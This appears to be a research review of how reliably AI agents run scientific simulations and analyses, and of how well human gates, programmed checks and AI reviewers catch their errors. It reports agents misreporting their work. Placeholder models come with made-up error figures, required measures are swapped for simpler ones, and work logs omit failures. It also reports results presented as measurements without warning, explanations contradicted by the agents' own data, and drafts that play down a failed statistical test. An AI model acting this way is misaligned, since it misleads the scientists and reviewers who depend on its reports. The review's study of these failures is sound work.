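In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents built models of factories. Of 243 attempts, 30 produced a model that ran but gave a wrong answer, and the only other failures were attempts that hit a limit. Half of the wrong answers came from the same mistake about an operator's break. The agent stopped the two workstations but not the operator, so the software counted the break as working time and reported that the operator was busy 94% of the time instead of 88%.

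An automatic check that each model could be built and run caught none of these errors. The researchers also planted 45 errors in correct models, and the check caught only four, all of which were missing connections that stopped the production line. Models with wrong units, capacities or routes still ran. Even a check on the results can miss an error if it tests the wrong thing. This happened with the inlet speed in the graphene study, and Chiang and He found the error only 13 prompts later.

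Silent errors are also common in astrophysics. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested the agent CMBAgent on 18 tasks. Fourteen of them used CAMB, a program that calculates properties of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Each attempt's score, from 0 to 1, was the accuracy of the input parameters multiplied by the accuracy of the resulting curve.

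With access to CAMB's documentation, the agent scored 0.85 on average. Without it, the average was 0.15, although 62% of attempts still produced a complete output file. In about 47% of attempts, the input parameters were mostly right but the curve was wrong. The agent did badly on two tasks even with the documentation. In one, most attempts left out an option that affects the scale of the output, and the curve was wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

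The other four tasks were small research projects. In one, the agent used observations of exploding stars to estimate two quantities, including the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding. These data can't determine the Hubble constant on their own, because changing it has the same effect as changing the assumed brightness of the stars. The agent began by assuming that every value between 50 and 90 was equally likely, and the data couldn't narrow that range, but it still reported the result as a measurement. The middle of the range is 70, close to what astronomers measure, so a reader could easily mistake the agent's result for a finding.

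Rawat and Flek's prompt explicitly asks for an estimate of the Hubble constant, although they say the agent departed from its instructions by giving one. The agent's fault was that it didn't warn the user. It also gave no adequate warning in the other three projects. In one of these, five attempts to estimate the mass of the dark matter around the same galaxy gave results that differed by a factor of up to 800. The comparison used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current agents.

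In *gwBenchmarks*, Islam, Wadekar and Zhou (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They gave 15 agent configurations eight tasks from gravitational-wave astronomy, most of which involved building fast approximations of computationally demanding simulations. The agents tested their own work as they went, and a separate program scored the finished product.

The agents' own tests were often unreliable. Claude Opus 4.7 tested its gravitational-wave model on only 20 examples from the validation set, and GPT-5.4 Mini used 64. Several agents replaced the required error measure with a simpler one. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted placeholder models with made-up error figures in four tasks. Some of this work would have passed as successful without the separate scoring program.

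Performance varied greatly between tasks. Five agents predicted the frequencies at which black holes ring after a merger with a typical error of about one part in a trillion, but the best model of the full wave had an error about 30 times the target. Islam and colleagues also searched the agents' work logs for 21 phrases indicating a negative result, and found none in the logs of nine of the 13 agents they scored. The search could have missed admissions that were worded differently, but a team that relied on these logs to learn what had gone wrong might not have found out.

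### Right results with wrong explanations

An agent can get a correct result for the cases it tested but explain it wrongly. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) asked agents to find a way to tell muons from electrons, two kinds of particle that produce flashes of light as they pass a sensor in ice. The agents used Geant4, a program that simulates particles travelling through matter, and examined when each photon reached the sensor.

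Eulig ran 20 attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two versions of Gemini 2.5. In four of the Claude attempts and three of the Gemini attempts, the agent's own data supported its result but contradicted the explanation it used to defend that result.

In three of the Claude attempts, the agent made the same mistake. It calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each flash. At 10 metres, the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so the agent concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. But the electron flashes contained about eight times as many photons, which made a few very late arrivals more likely. Late arrivals lengthen a flash, so its first quarter covers more time.

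Eulig recalculated the share for the first nanosecond of every flash, and the order reversed, with 37% for muons and 17% for electrons. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only a few photons, the difference the agents had relied on disappeared.

The agent's rule works for someone whose sensor is always 10 metres away. Eulig accepts that testing only the results can be enough when later use resembles the test conditions. But the explanation matters when someone wants to apply the finding elsewhere. For example, an engineer who misunderstands why a screen calmed the air at one entrance may recommend the same screen for a building where it has no effect.

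The agents did much better with more guidance. When Eulig gave them the formula for a reliable measure, Claude applied it correctly in all five of its attempts and pointed out that the measure became unreliable at 25 metres. In five other attempts, the prompt contained a false claim about the physics, which the agent rejected each time after looking at the data. But in one of these, it then defended its own choice of measure with claims that its data contradicted.

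Eulig classified the attempts alone, and each version of the prompt had only five attempts with Claude. The study shows that the problem occurs in capable models, but it doesn't establish how often.

### Will stronger models fix this?

Many of the failures above come from cheap or older models. There is good evidence that stronger models do better, including Claude Opus 4.6's high success rate on FoamBench.

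*OSWorld-Science* (September 2026) tested 12 models on 146 tasks in scientific software, including OpenFOAM. The agents worked from screenshots and controlled the mouse and keyboard. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average score, 73.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 57.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 57.4%. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 scored 26.3%. These averages include partial credit.

Some runs failed to produce the required file, which is at least easy to notice. This happened in 1% to 25% of runs for the four best models, compared with 60% to 78% for a group of weaker models.

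Many of the remaining failures are harder to spot. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 58% on average, so they fell short of full marks on at least 42% of tasks. At most 25% of their runs delivered nothing, so in roughly two-fifths or more of their unsuccessful runs they must have delivered a file containing an error.

One of those files came from a chemistry task in which Claude Opus 5 had to reconstruct a complicated molecule from a drawing. It misread how some of the bonds were oriented in space. To check its work, it converted the structure into another format and back, and recalculated the formula. The results agreed because every check started from the same misreading, and the answer scored zero. Comparing the structure with the original drawing could have revealed the error. Hamdi and colleagues found the same weakness in some of the tests that agents wrote for their own code.

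Even a low error rate matters in a study with many runs. If each of the 108 flow calculations for Leeds had an independent 1% chance of a silent error, the chance of at least one error would be

$$1-0.99^{108}\approx 66\%$$

One wrong calculation might not change the council's decision, since it affects only one wind direction in one of the three cases. But each study includes several runs, so a 99% success rate for single runs doesn't mean that 99% of studies will succeed.

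Benchmarks can show that crashes, missing files and mismatches with a reference are becoming rarer, but they are less informative about errors that can't be checked against a reference. The OpenFOAM benchmarks above give the agent a specification and compare its output with a prepared reference, which is usually another simulation. They don't test whether the agent would notice that the council gives two different distances for the surrounding buildings, whether the simulated wind matches the wind in the street, or whether the agent would put the café terrace in the right comfort category. Stronger models may well make fewer of these mistakes too, but a higher benchmark score wouldn't show it.

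## Do human checkpoints make the results more reliable?

One way to catch errors that leave no trace is to have an engineer review the work before it goes out. For the Leeds wind study, an engineer could approve the plan and later the finished report. Researchers have hardly measured how much such human checkpoints help in simulation. In the tests of MarkovSim, for instance, another AI model took the engineer's role. The most informative experiment comes from economics.

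### The HLER experiment

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a system that produces a research paper from a dataset. Economic research differs from simulation, but both involve a long chain of choices and can end in a plausible but wrong conclusion.

In HLER, a language model proposes research questions, criticises the study design and writes the paper. Ordinary code prepares the data and does the statistics. The work stops at three checkpoints, where a person chooses the question, approves the method for separating cause from coincidence (the "identification strategy") and decides whether the paper can be released.

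The comparison system had no gates, and the language model wrote its own code for the data and statistics. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same prompts for the reasoning tasks they shared. Each system ran 25 times on each of four datasets. Three experts with doctoral-level training then judged every run on three criteria, and the majority decided.

| | HLER | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|
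| The data could answer the question | 83% | 37% |
| The identification strategy was credible | 65% | 31% |
| The text matched the results and sources | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

Invented references and facts were the main fault in 21 runs of the comparison system and three runs of HLER. Mismatches between the results and the text fell from 18 with the comparison system to three with HLER.

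Zhu and colleagues expected the largest benefit on the datasets least familiar to the model. As a rough measure of familiarity, they counted the search results for each dataset in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. As predicted, the largest benefit was on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, which had only two results, and failures there fell from 88% to 16%. The other three datasets didn't fit the prediction. The smallest benefit, a drop in failures from 64% to 20%, was on a survey of older Chinese adults, which had 5,175 results, while two datasets with more than 15,000 results each benefited more.

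### Gates or ordinary code?

The main comparison can't show how much the gates contributed, because HLER also used ordinary code for the data and statistics. Zhu and colleagues therefore did another 80 runs on two of the datasets, 20 for each combination of gates on or off and ordinary code on or off.

| Failed runs | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code for data and statistics | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
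| Code written by the language model | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Removing the gates from the full system added three failures in 20 runs. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a difference. Suppose the gates had no effect and 11 of the 40 runs in the top row would have failed anyway. The probability that four or fewer of those failures fall in the group with gates is

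$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{11-k}}{\binom{40}{11}}\approx 0.24$$

The two-sided p-value is 0.48, so if the gates had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would still appear about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 20% and 35%, the experiment would have needed about 140 runs in each group.

When the two rows are combined, 13 of 40 runs failed with gates and 21 of 40 failed without them (p = 0.11). With ordinary code, 11 of 40 runs failed, compared with 23 of 40 without it (p = 0.01). The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that ordinary code reduced failures, but only weak evidence that the gates did.

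Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the gates and ordinary code may reinforce each other, because removing both added 50 percentage points, more than the combined 40 points from removing each alone (15 and 25). They rightly call this finding exploratory, since the extra ten points correspond to two runs out of 20.

The reason ordinary code helped is less clear. In the main experiment, data processing or failed code was the main fault in only one run of each system, even though the comparison system wrote its own code. Ordinary code may have helped by giving the language model reliable numbers to write about. The judges also recorded only one main fault per run, so coding errors may have gone uncounted in runs with a more serious fault.

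### What happens to the runs that a gate stops

Zhu and colleagues count a run as successfully containing a flaw if the person at the gate refuses to approve the flawed study. This is reasonable if the aim is to protect readers from bad papers, but it also means that a gate can lower the failure rate just by letting fewer papers through.

Suppose 35 of 100 runs are faulty and a gate stops 43 runs chosen at random. About 20 faulty papers get through, so the failure rate falls from 35% to 20%, the same fall as in the top row of the table. But only 57 papers get through in total, and 35% of them are still faulty. If a share $e$ of all runs is faulty, and the gate stops a share $s$ of the faulty runs and a share $f$ of the sound ones, the share of faulty papers among those delivered is

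$$\frac{e(1-s)}{e(1-s)+(1-e)(1-f)}$$

This is lower than $e$ only if $s$ is greater than $f$, that is, if the reviewer is more likely to stop a faulty run than a sound one. We need both shares to judge a gate, but Zhu and colleagues report neither.

The reported figures give a lower limit for the failure rate among delivered papers. In the main experiment, 35 of HLER's 100 runs had no credible identification strategy, but only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 flawed runs therefore didn't count, presumably because a gate stopped them. If so, HLER delivered at most 81 papers, and at least about 20% of them were faulty. HLER still did much better than the comparison system, whose failure rate was 72%, but its true failure rate among delivered papers may be well above 16%.

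In the Leeds study, stopping a flawed report would protect people on the café terrace, but the council would still have no answer until someone corrected the simulation and ran it again. That would use up some of the time that automation saved.

### Who made the decisions?

Zhu and colleagues write that a "human PI" (principal investigator, the researcher in charge of a study) made the gate decisions. They don't identify this person or say whether several people filled the role. Their methods also mention "gate-specific approval agents" that were active only in HLER. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) described an earlier version with two gates, where a human researcher chose the question and decided whether to publish. A person probably made the decisions in the later experiment too, perhaps with help from an AI agent, but the methods leave this unclear.

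Across both parts of the experiment, HLER ran 140 times with its three gates on, so there were up to 420 gate decisions. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long these took, what the person looked at or whether someone else would have decided differently. A team that copied the gates but gave them to a busy or less experienced reviewer might get quite different results.

The three expert judges weren't supposed to know which system had produced each run. But the record of a stopped run ends with the gate decision, so they could have recognised at least some of HLER's runs.

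### How reviewers miss errors

Competent reviewers with the authority to reject a result can still miss errors. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer recommends without checking it enough. A fluent explanation can make this worse. In the graphene study, Claude spent three rounds of questions defending a growth rate that was far too fast, and a reviewer who judged the result by its explanation might well have approved it.

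Attention also fades when errors are rare. An engineer who reviews eight studies a day, one in 20 of them faulty, will see an error about every two and a half days. If a better agent cuts the error rate to one in 200, the engineer will see one about every five weeks. Fewer bad results reach the engineer, who then has less practice in spotting them and more reason to expect that the next study is fine.

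The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) summarises her argument that automation leaves people to watch for rare, serious failures while they lose the skills to deal with them. It also cites Endsley's 2023 argument that more capable AI is harder for people to understand, although they still have to monitor it and step in when necessary. An engineer who sees only the final report has to reconstruct how the model was built before judging it, whereas one who approves every small step has followed the work throughout.

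Da Silva and colleagues give the example of A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California. In 2023, its researchers reported that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new, and *Nature* later published a correction. People had approved the original paper before publication without catching the errors that these outside specialists found. This is a single case in an opinion article, so it can't show how often approval fails.

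When checking is optional, scientists often move on without it, at least within the same conversation. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists exchanged with ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about one-third of their requests, and more often when a request required more expertise. Some may have checked other answers elsewhere, for example by running the code or reading the original paper. Time is probably part of the reason scientists move on without checking. Scientists surveyed for Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, reported substantial demand for verifying AI output.

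### When a person makes the result worse

A reviewer can also reject or wrongly change work that was right. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI and asked whether people and AI together do better than either alone. They measured the differences with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation.

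People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average human-AI combination does better than about 70% of people alone. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, the combinations did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). By the same calculation, the average combination does better than only about 36% of the results from the better of the two.

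Their 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, gave similar results: 0.64 compared with people alone and −0.23 compared with the better of the two. It included 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) divides its results by who was better at the task:

| Better at the task alone | Combination compared with the better one |
|---|---|
| Person | +0.46 |
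| AI | −0.54 |

Adding a person tended to improve the result when the person was better than the AI, and to worsen it when the AI was better. Results typically got worse on decision tasks and tended to improve on creative ones. A human checkpoint is a decision task, so it may not make the results more reliable.

But the results behind these averages vary widely between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022–23. In the 2026 update, the comparison with the better of the two rests on only 54 experiments, and leaving out eight unusual ones reduces the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. The update was itself largely automated. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

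The experiments also differ from a typical simulation gate. In many of them, the person and the AI work on the same answer, and the score measures only that answer's quality. An engineer at a gate can ask for another run or consult a colleague. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that this is a correlation. In the Leeds study, such a division might mean that software converts the units and the engineer considers how the café terrace is used.

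Whether people or AI agents are better at a task can also change quickly. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) reported that people with tools scored 80.7% on a set of office tasks, while the best AI agent scored about 60%. Newer models may have narrowed or closed that gap. A human checkpoint that improved results when a team introduced it could make them worse a year later.

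Zhu and colleagues also have a mathematical model of when a gate is worth the effort. A researcher has a fixed amount of attention for one stage of the work, and spends a share $\lambda$ of it at a gate and the rest on general oversight. The best share is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{1}{\psi_A}\ln\left(\frac{\chi\, n\, \psi_A}{\psi_Z}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of candidate outputs the AI produces at that stage, $\chi$ is larger when the candidates are closer in quality, and $\psi_A$ and $\psi_Z$ measure how much good a unit of attention does at the gate and in general oversight, respectively. If $\chi n \psi_A$ is no larger than $\psi_Z$, the best share is zero and the stage should have no gate of its own, even though the model was built to explain the value of gates. The model may be too favourable to gates because it assumes that attention there always reduces problems and has no term for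 a reviewer who rejects good work. Nobody has measured its parameters for a real team.

### More reviewers

A team could add a second reviewer in case the first misses an error. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) tested larger teams in 1,482 sessions on archaeology tasks, such as using tables of measurements to find the century in which copper use first peaked.

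An AI agent worked alone or with one or two simulated people, one focused on data analysis and the other on interpreting the question. The agent and the simulated people all ran on DeepSeek V3.2. In some teams, the participants first agreed on who knew what, which actions needed approval and who would give it. Those actions then couldn't go ahead until they were approved.

| Team | Score without agreed roles | Score with agreed roles and gates |
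|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | – |
| Agent and data analyst | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The team of three did worse than the agent alone when it had no agreed roles. It did best with both agreed roles and gates, but exchanged about three times as many messages. Gates alone didn't help this team much. It scored 0.64 when Kotalwar and colleagues assigned the approvals without letting the team agree on roles.

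Each average has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The simulated people also had the same underlying knowledge as the agent they were checking, so a real specialist might have noticed errors that all of them missed. The experiment is better evidence of how teams can lose good advice than of how much a human reviewer would add.

### What makes a gate work

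When a checkpoint occurs determines which errors a reviewer can still correct. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven levels of human intervention in an AI system that writes machine-learning papers. The system wrote on the same ten topics at each level, and a paper needed a score of at least 5 out of 10 to be accepted. The table shows six of the levels.

| Intervention | Valid papers | Accepted |
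|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 |
| Before the experiment only | 8 | 3 |
| After the experiment only | 6 | 3 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5 |
| Six selected points, before and after | 8 | 7 |
| Approval at every stage | 10 | 5 |

Early advice could make a study feasible, for example by cutting an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Late advice could correct exaggerated claims, but it couldn't supply measurements the system had never made. Having people approve every stage produced fewer acceptable papers than having them intervene at six selected points. Liu and colleagues think approvals at unimportant stages added noise but no information.

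With ten topics per level, the difference between seven accepted papers and five could easily be due to chance. Kotalwar and colleagues also report that the experiment had no live human participants, so it tested the timing and content of advice but not whether a tired engineer would have given it.

An early checkpoint can also keep the result from influencing the criteria. In HLER, the person has to approve the identification strategy before seeing the final estimates. If the Leeds consultant found a wind speed of 3.5 m/s on the café terrace, the terrace would fail the 2.5 m/s limit for frequent sitting but meet the 4 m/s limit for occasional sitting. A consultant who chose the category after seeing that speed might be tempted to choose the one that lets the terrace pass.

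The reviewer also has to be able to judge the specific question at that checkpoint. Someone who knows the site can say how people will use the terrace but may not know whether the airflow was still changing when averaging began. A turbulence expert may be able to judge the airflow but not how the terrace will be used. The results of Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the reviewer has to add something at that checkpoint to what the AI can already do, which takes more than general competence.

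Even a good reviewer needs the right evidence. In one of Liu and colleagues' automated runs, the system compared eight ways of testing a statistical model and reported exactly zero bias for all of them. The zeros made the comparison meaningless, but they passed an automatic check for invented numbers because the run had actually produced them. In the version with six selected points, the advice included checking whether the methods' results differed, and the new experiment found differences.

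An agent's summary may play down the problem a reviewer most needs to see. In one HLER run, the system studied whether a health insurance scheme in rural China had reduced inflammation, using city residents for comparison. The method works only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and a statistical test showed that they weren't. Early drafts understated this problem and presented an analysis of part of the data as a possible remedy. The paper stated the problem explicitly only after several rounds of AI review, and the person at the final checkpoint then refused to approve it. A reviewer who had seen only an early draft might have approved the paper.

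Scientists asked for similar evidence when the research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 of them, from the natural, applied and social sciences, for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026). Their conditions for trusting an agent concerned validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Several already compared AI answers with the original publications. Ai2 concludes that checking the final answer isn't enough, because researchers may also need to know which sources the agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and which information it accessed. For a wind study, a reviewer would want the list of assumptions, the inlet conditions and the mesh comparison as well as the comfort map.

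The scientists interviewed disagreed about which tasks to hand over to AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), Ai2 describes the study as exploratory and says it doesn't represent the views of scientists in general. The interviews show what some scientists want from a review, but the study didn't test whether such a review would help them find more errors.

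Finally, the reviewer needs the power to stop the work. In one of Kotalwar and colleagues' sessions without gates, the simulated data analyst asked for broader evidence before the team decided when copper first peaked. The agent continued with its own method and answered the 9th century BCE, but the correct answer was the 35th. In the same task with gates, the agent had to address the analyst's question before recording an answer, and it revised its calculation. Similarly, if an engineer can only comment on the Leeds report, the developer can submit it without addressing the comments.

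## Can automatic checks or AI reviewers replace the human reviewer?

Code can take over the checking wherever someone has worked out in advance what to check. A program applies the same test every time, while a tired engineer may approve the last study of the day without reading it properly. The HLER experiment also produced stronger evidence for ordinary code than for human gates. AI reviewers can look for problems that nobody wrote a test for, but those that researchers have measured either reject a lot of sound work or miss many errors.

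The most detailed evidence on programmed checks comes from the GEOS system that Taverniers and colleagues built for simulating carbon dioxide storage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes part of the input deck, and ordinary code accepts or rejects the finished simulation.

### Five checks on one simulation

The code checks each simulation in five stages, three before the solver starts and two after it stops.

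| Stage | What the code compares | A fault it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Input structure | The deck with the formal rules of the GEOS input language | A missing attribute |
| Physical admissibility | The values with physical limits and with each other | Rock with a negative density |
| Fidelity of the input | The deck with the request | Injection at the wrong rate |
| Physics of the result | The computed fields with physical laws | More carbon dioxide in the rock than the wells injected |
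| Fidelity of the output | The saved results with the request or a reference simulation | A simulation that ends too early |

The system accepts a simulation only if the solver finishes and every applicable check passes. If the code can't find the data for a required check, it records the result as incomplete and does not accept it.

When a check fails, the code applies a prepared correction if it has one. Otherwise, the language model can propose a limited change. For user-supplied decks, this must be a single local edit, and code confirms that the rest of the deck still works. Taverniers and colleagues tested this on three decks with planted faults, such as a reference to a solver that didn't exist. One edit fixed each deck, and the system left two sound decks unchanged. They had picked faults they knew the system could repair, so the test doesn't show how often it would repair others.

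### Valid files, wrong physics

Taverniers and colleagues ran 80 attempts to find out which parts of the system mattered. Half simulated a plume of carbon dioxide rising through rock, and half simulated a pair of wells. They added one component at a time and ran 20 attempts with each version.

| Version | Valid input structure | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without documentation | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
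| Documentation, example decks and instructions added | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Code that repairs the deck's structure added | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Code that builds the physical setup added | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With documentation, the model wrote decks that GEOS could read, but the decks still described the wrong situation. In the version with documentation and structural repair, all ten plume attempts had the wrong initial pressure and temperature. Nine of the ten two-well attempts broke the required relation between the pressure in the wells and the pressure in the rock, and the tenth failed a pressure limit before the solver started.

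These pressures follow from a calculation. If the brine has a constant density $\rho$, the pressure at depth $d$ is

$$p(d)=p_0+\rho g d$$

where $p_0$ is the pressure at the top and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With a density of 1,050 kg/m³, the pressure at 2,000 m is about 20.7 MPa. A language model might write a round 20 MPa for the injection well. This looks reasonable, but the pressure in the well would be lower than in the surrounding rock, so no carbon dioxide would flow into the rock. The system's code calculates the density from the fluid model that GEOS will use, and then sets the well pressures to match.

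The structural repairs were also necessary. Taverniers and colleagues had the code build the physical setup in 20 saved decks. Only nine passed without the structural repairs, but all 20 passed with them. Most of the rejected decks lacked a pressure calculation that the well controls depended on.

The final score of 20 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 100%. It applies only to these two problems, which Taverniers and colleagues had used while developing the code, and a simulation was "accepted" if it passed checks written by the same team. The experiment shows that the code can build and recognise a setup its developers had in mind, but it did not test the code on an unfamiliar problem.

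The system also went from a written description to an accepted result on a harder problem, in which rock can slip along three faults. This took 10.9 minutes without human help, and the mass of stored carbon dioxide was within 0.4 kg of the requested 60 million kg. But none of the faults slipped or opened during the simulation, so this run didn't test the most difficult part of the physics.

### A perfect mass balance for the wrong injection

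During development, one request called for injecting carbon dioxide at 2 kg/s for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The total should have been

$$2\ \text{kg/s}\times1460\ \text{days}\times86{,}400\ \text{s/day}=252{,}288{,}000\ \text{kg}$$

The language model wrote decks that set injection at 5 or 10 kg/s and didn't stop it on day 1,460. At 10 kg/s for the full 3,650 days, the wells would inject 12.5 times the requested amount. The mass balance check still passed, because it compares the increase in stored carbon dioxide with the amount injected in the same simulation, and injecting too much raises both.

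Taverniers and colleagues responded by having code write the injection schedule and compare it with the request. After the run, the code also compares the stored mass with the requested 252,288,000 kg and checks that it stayed constant during monitoring. Five new runs passed all the checks, and the largest error in the stored mass was about 160 kg.

Each of these comparisons can catch errors that the other misses. The output check allows a deviation of 1%, so an injection that ran 14 days too long would pass because it would add only 0.96% to the stored mass. Comparing the deck with the request would reveal the wrong stopping time.

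### Seven planted defects

Taverniers and colleagues tested what the later checks could find on their own. They switched off the checks that normally run before the solver and put seven defects, one at a time, into a sound input deck.

| Defect | What happened |
|---|---|
| Negative stiffness | GEOS stopped at the start |
| Impossible Poisson's ratio (0.95) | GEOS stopped at the start |
| Solver assigned to a region that doesn't exist | GEOS stopped at the start |
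| Rock grains softer than the rock they form | GEOS stopped at the start |
| Porosity of 1.8, so more pore space than rock | The run finished, but failed the physics check |
| Rock with a negative density | The run finished and passed |
| Caprock as permeable as the storage layer | The run finished and passed |

The negative rock density passed because the post-run check looks at the fluid's density, not the rock's. The complete system would have stopped this deck before the solver started, because its admissibility checks include rock density.

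The caprock error is harder to catch. Caprock is the layer that is supposed to keep the carbon dioxide underground, so it should be much less permeable than the layer below. The planted permeability was a normal value, but for a different layer. The results matched those of the correct deck over the simulated period, so no check on the output could have detected the error. Over a longer period, the same error might change whether the simulation shows the carbon dioxide staying in place.

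Finding this error requires comparing each layer's permeability with the value requested for that layer. One of the system's general checks covers permeability, but it passes if any value in the deck is within a factor of 12 of the requested one. This can catch a unit conversion mistake, but not values swapped between two layers.

In a separate test, Taverniers and colleagues fed 15 violations directly into the physics checks, which detected all of them and raised no false alarms on sound data. So the checks work well for the faults they target. The two defects that got through involved quantities or relationships that the active checks didn't cover.

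A simulation can also pass the physics checks and still be inaccurate. Taverniers and colleagues lengthened the first time step of one simulation from about 17 minutes to about 12 days and switched off a feature that stabilises the solver. The run finished and passed the physics checks, but some results differed from the original simulation by up to 8.6%. The system could reject the run only because it had the original for comparison. A team simulating a new site would have no original, so it would need to repeat the calculation with smaller steps.

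Even with a reference, agreement on one quantity can be misleading. Taverniers and colleagues reran an expert's GEOS deck for a standard storage problem and compared the results with published GEOS results. The amount of mobile carbon dioxide in one part of the reservoir agreed to within 1.6%, but after 1,000 simulated years, the amount in the seal was 3.2 times the published value. They calculated their amounts from saved files, while the published amounts were computed inside the simulator. This may explain some of the difference.

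### A reviewer that rejects almost everything

Language models could fill some of these gaps, because they can compare a deck with a request without a separate rule for each possible mismatch. Taverniers and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a critic on 12 pairs of decks. Each pair had one sound deck and one that contradicted an explicit requirement in a way the programmed checks didn't cover.

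The critic found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one of the 12 sound decks and sent the other 11 to a person. If ten of 100 decks were faulty, a critic with these rates would send more than 90 to a person, most of which would be sound. Taverniers and colleagues had required it to approve at least 11 of the 12 sound decks, so they left it out of the main system.

In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested an AI reviewer on a larger scale. A constitutive model describes how a material deforms under load, and many simulations need one. An agent called the Creator writes the model as a small neural network. A second agent, the Inspector, reads the code and judges whether it meets nine physical constraints. For example, the energy stored in the material must not depend on the direction from which an observer views it.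 If the Inspector finds a violation, the Creator must revise the model.

Both agents ran on the same language model, either Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.5. They produced models for brain tissue, pig skin and two sets of rubber data. Numerical tests then determined which of these models really met the constraints.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid models, Creator alone | 90% | 47% |
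| Valid models, with Inspector | 95% | 60% |
| Valid models, with an Inspector that could run the numerical tests | 93% | 83% |
| Rejected models that were in fact valid (Inspector without tests) | 97% | 37% |

About one in ten of the models that Opus wrote without a reviewer were physically invalid, and the Inspector seems to have halved that share. But almost all the models it rejected were valid, so its rejections alone can't explain the improvement. Suppose the Creator proposes 100 models, of which 90 are valid, and the Inspector rejects 15. If 97% of the rejected models are valid, the share of valid models among the remaining 85 is

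$$\frac{90-0.97\times15}{85}\approx 89\%$$

Rejection alone would therefore make the result slightly worse. The gain may have come from the revisions that followed, or from chance. With ten runs on each of four datasets and three models per run, the difference between 90% and 95% is about six models out of 120. If the Inspector had no effect and the models were independent, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in five. The improvement with Kimi is harder to attribute to chance.

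Allowing the Inspector to run the numerical tests helped Kimi a great deal but not Opus. Tacke and colleagues had told the Inspector to use the tests only when it was uncertain, because they wanted to measure what the language models could judge for themselves. Opus mostly followed this instruction and ran one or two tests, but it was sometimes wrongly confident that a model met a constraint, so it didn't run the test that would have exposed the error. In practice, a team that has a reliable numerical test should run it on every model. An Inspector added only about $0.25 per run with Opus, so even a small benefit could be worth the cost.

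### A whole panel of AI reviewers

In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents most of the review process of a large physics collaboration. Their framework, Just Furnish Context (JFC), analyses data from particle colliders and uses simulations to estimate what the detectors should record. Claude Opus 4.8 did the analysis, filled the reviewer roles and, as arbiter, decided whether the work could continue.

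The reviewers received different information. One saw only the original request and the finished work, so that it would judge the physics as an outsider. Another compared the work line by line with the field's conventions. A third used programmed checks to look for impossible results, such as a negative number of particle collisions or a detection efficiency above 100%. The arbiter wasn't allowed to downgrade warnings from these checks.

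JFC involved a person only once. Particle physicists usually hide the data that contain the answer until they have settled the method, so that the result can't influence their choices. JFC first analysed a random 10% of the hidden data, then stopped until a person approved the full analysis, asked for changes or ended the project.

The AI reviewers caught some serious mistakes. In one study of particle jets, the first draft claimed that the data ruled out several simulation programs. The reviewers traced this claim to an oversimplified treatment of correlated uncertainties, and the agents withdrew it.

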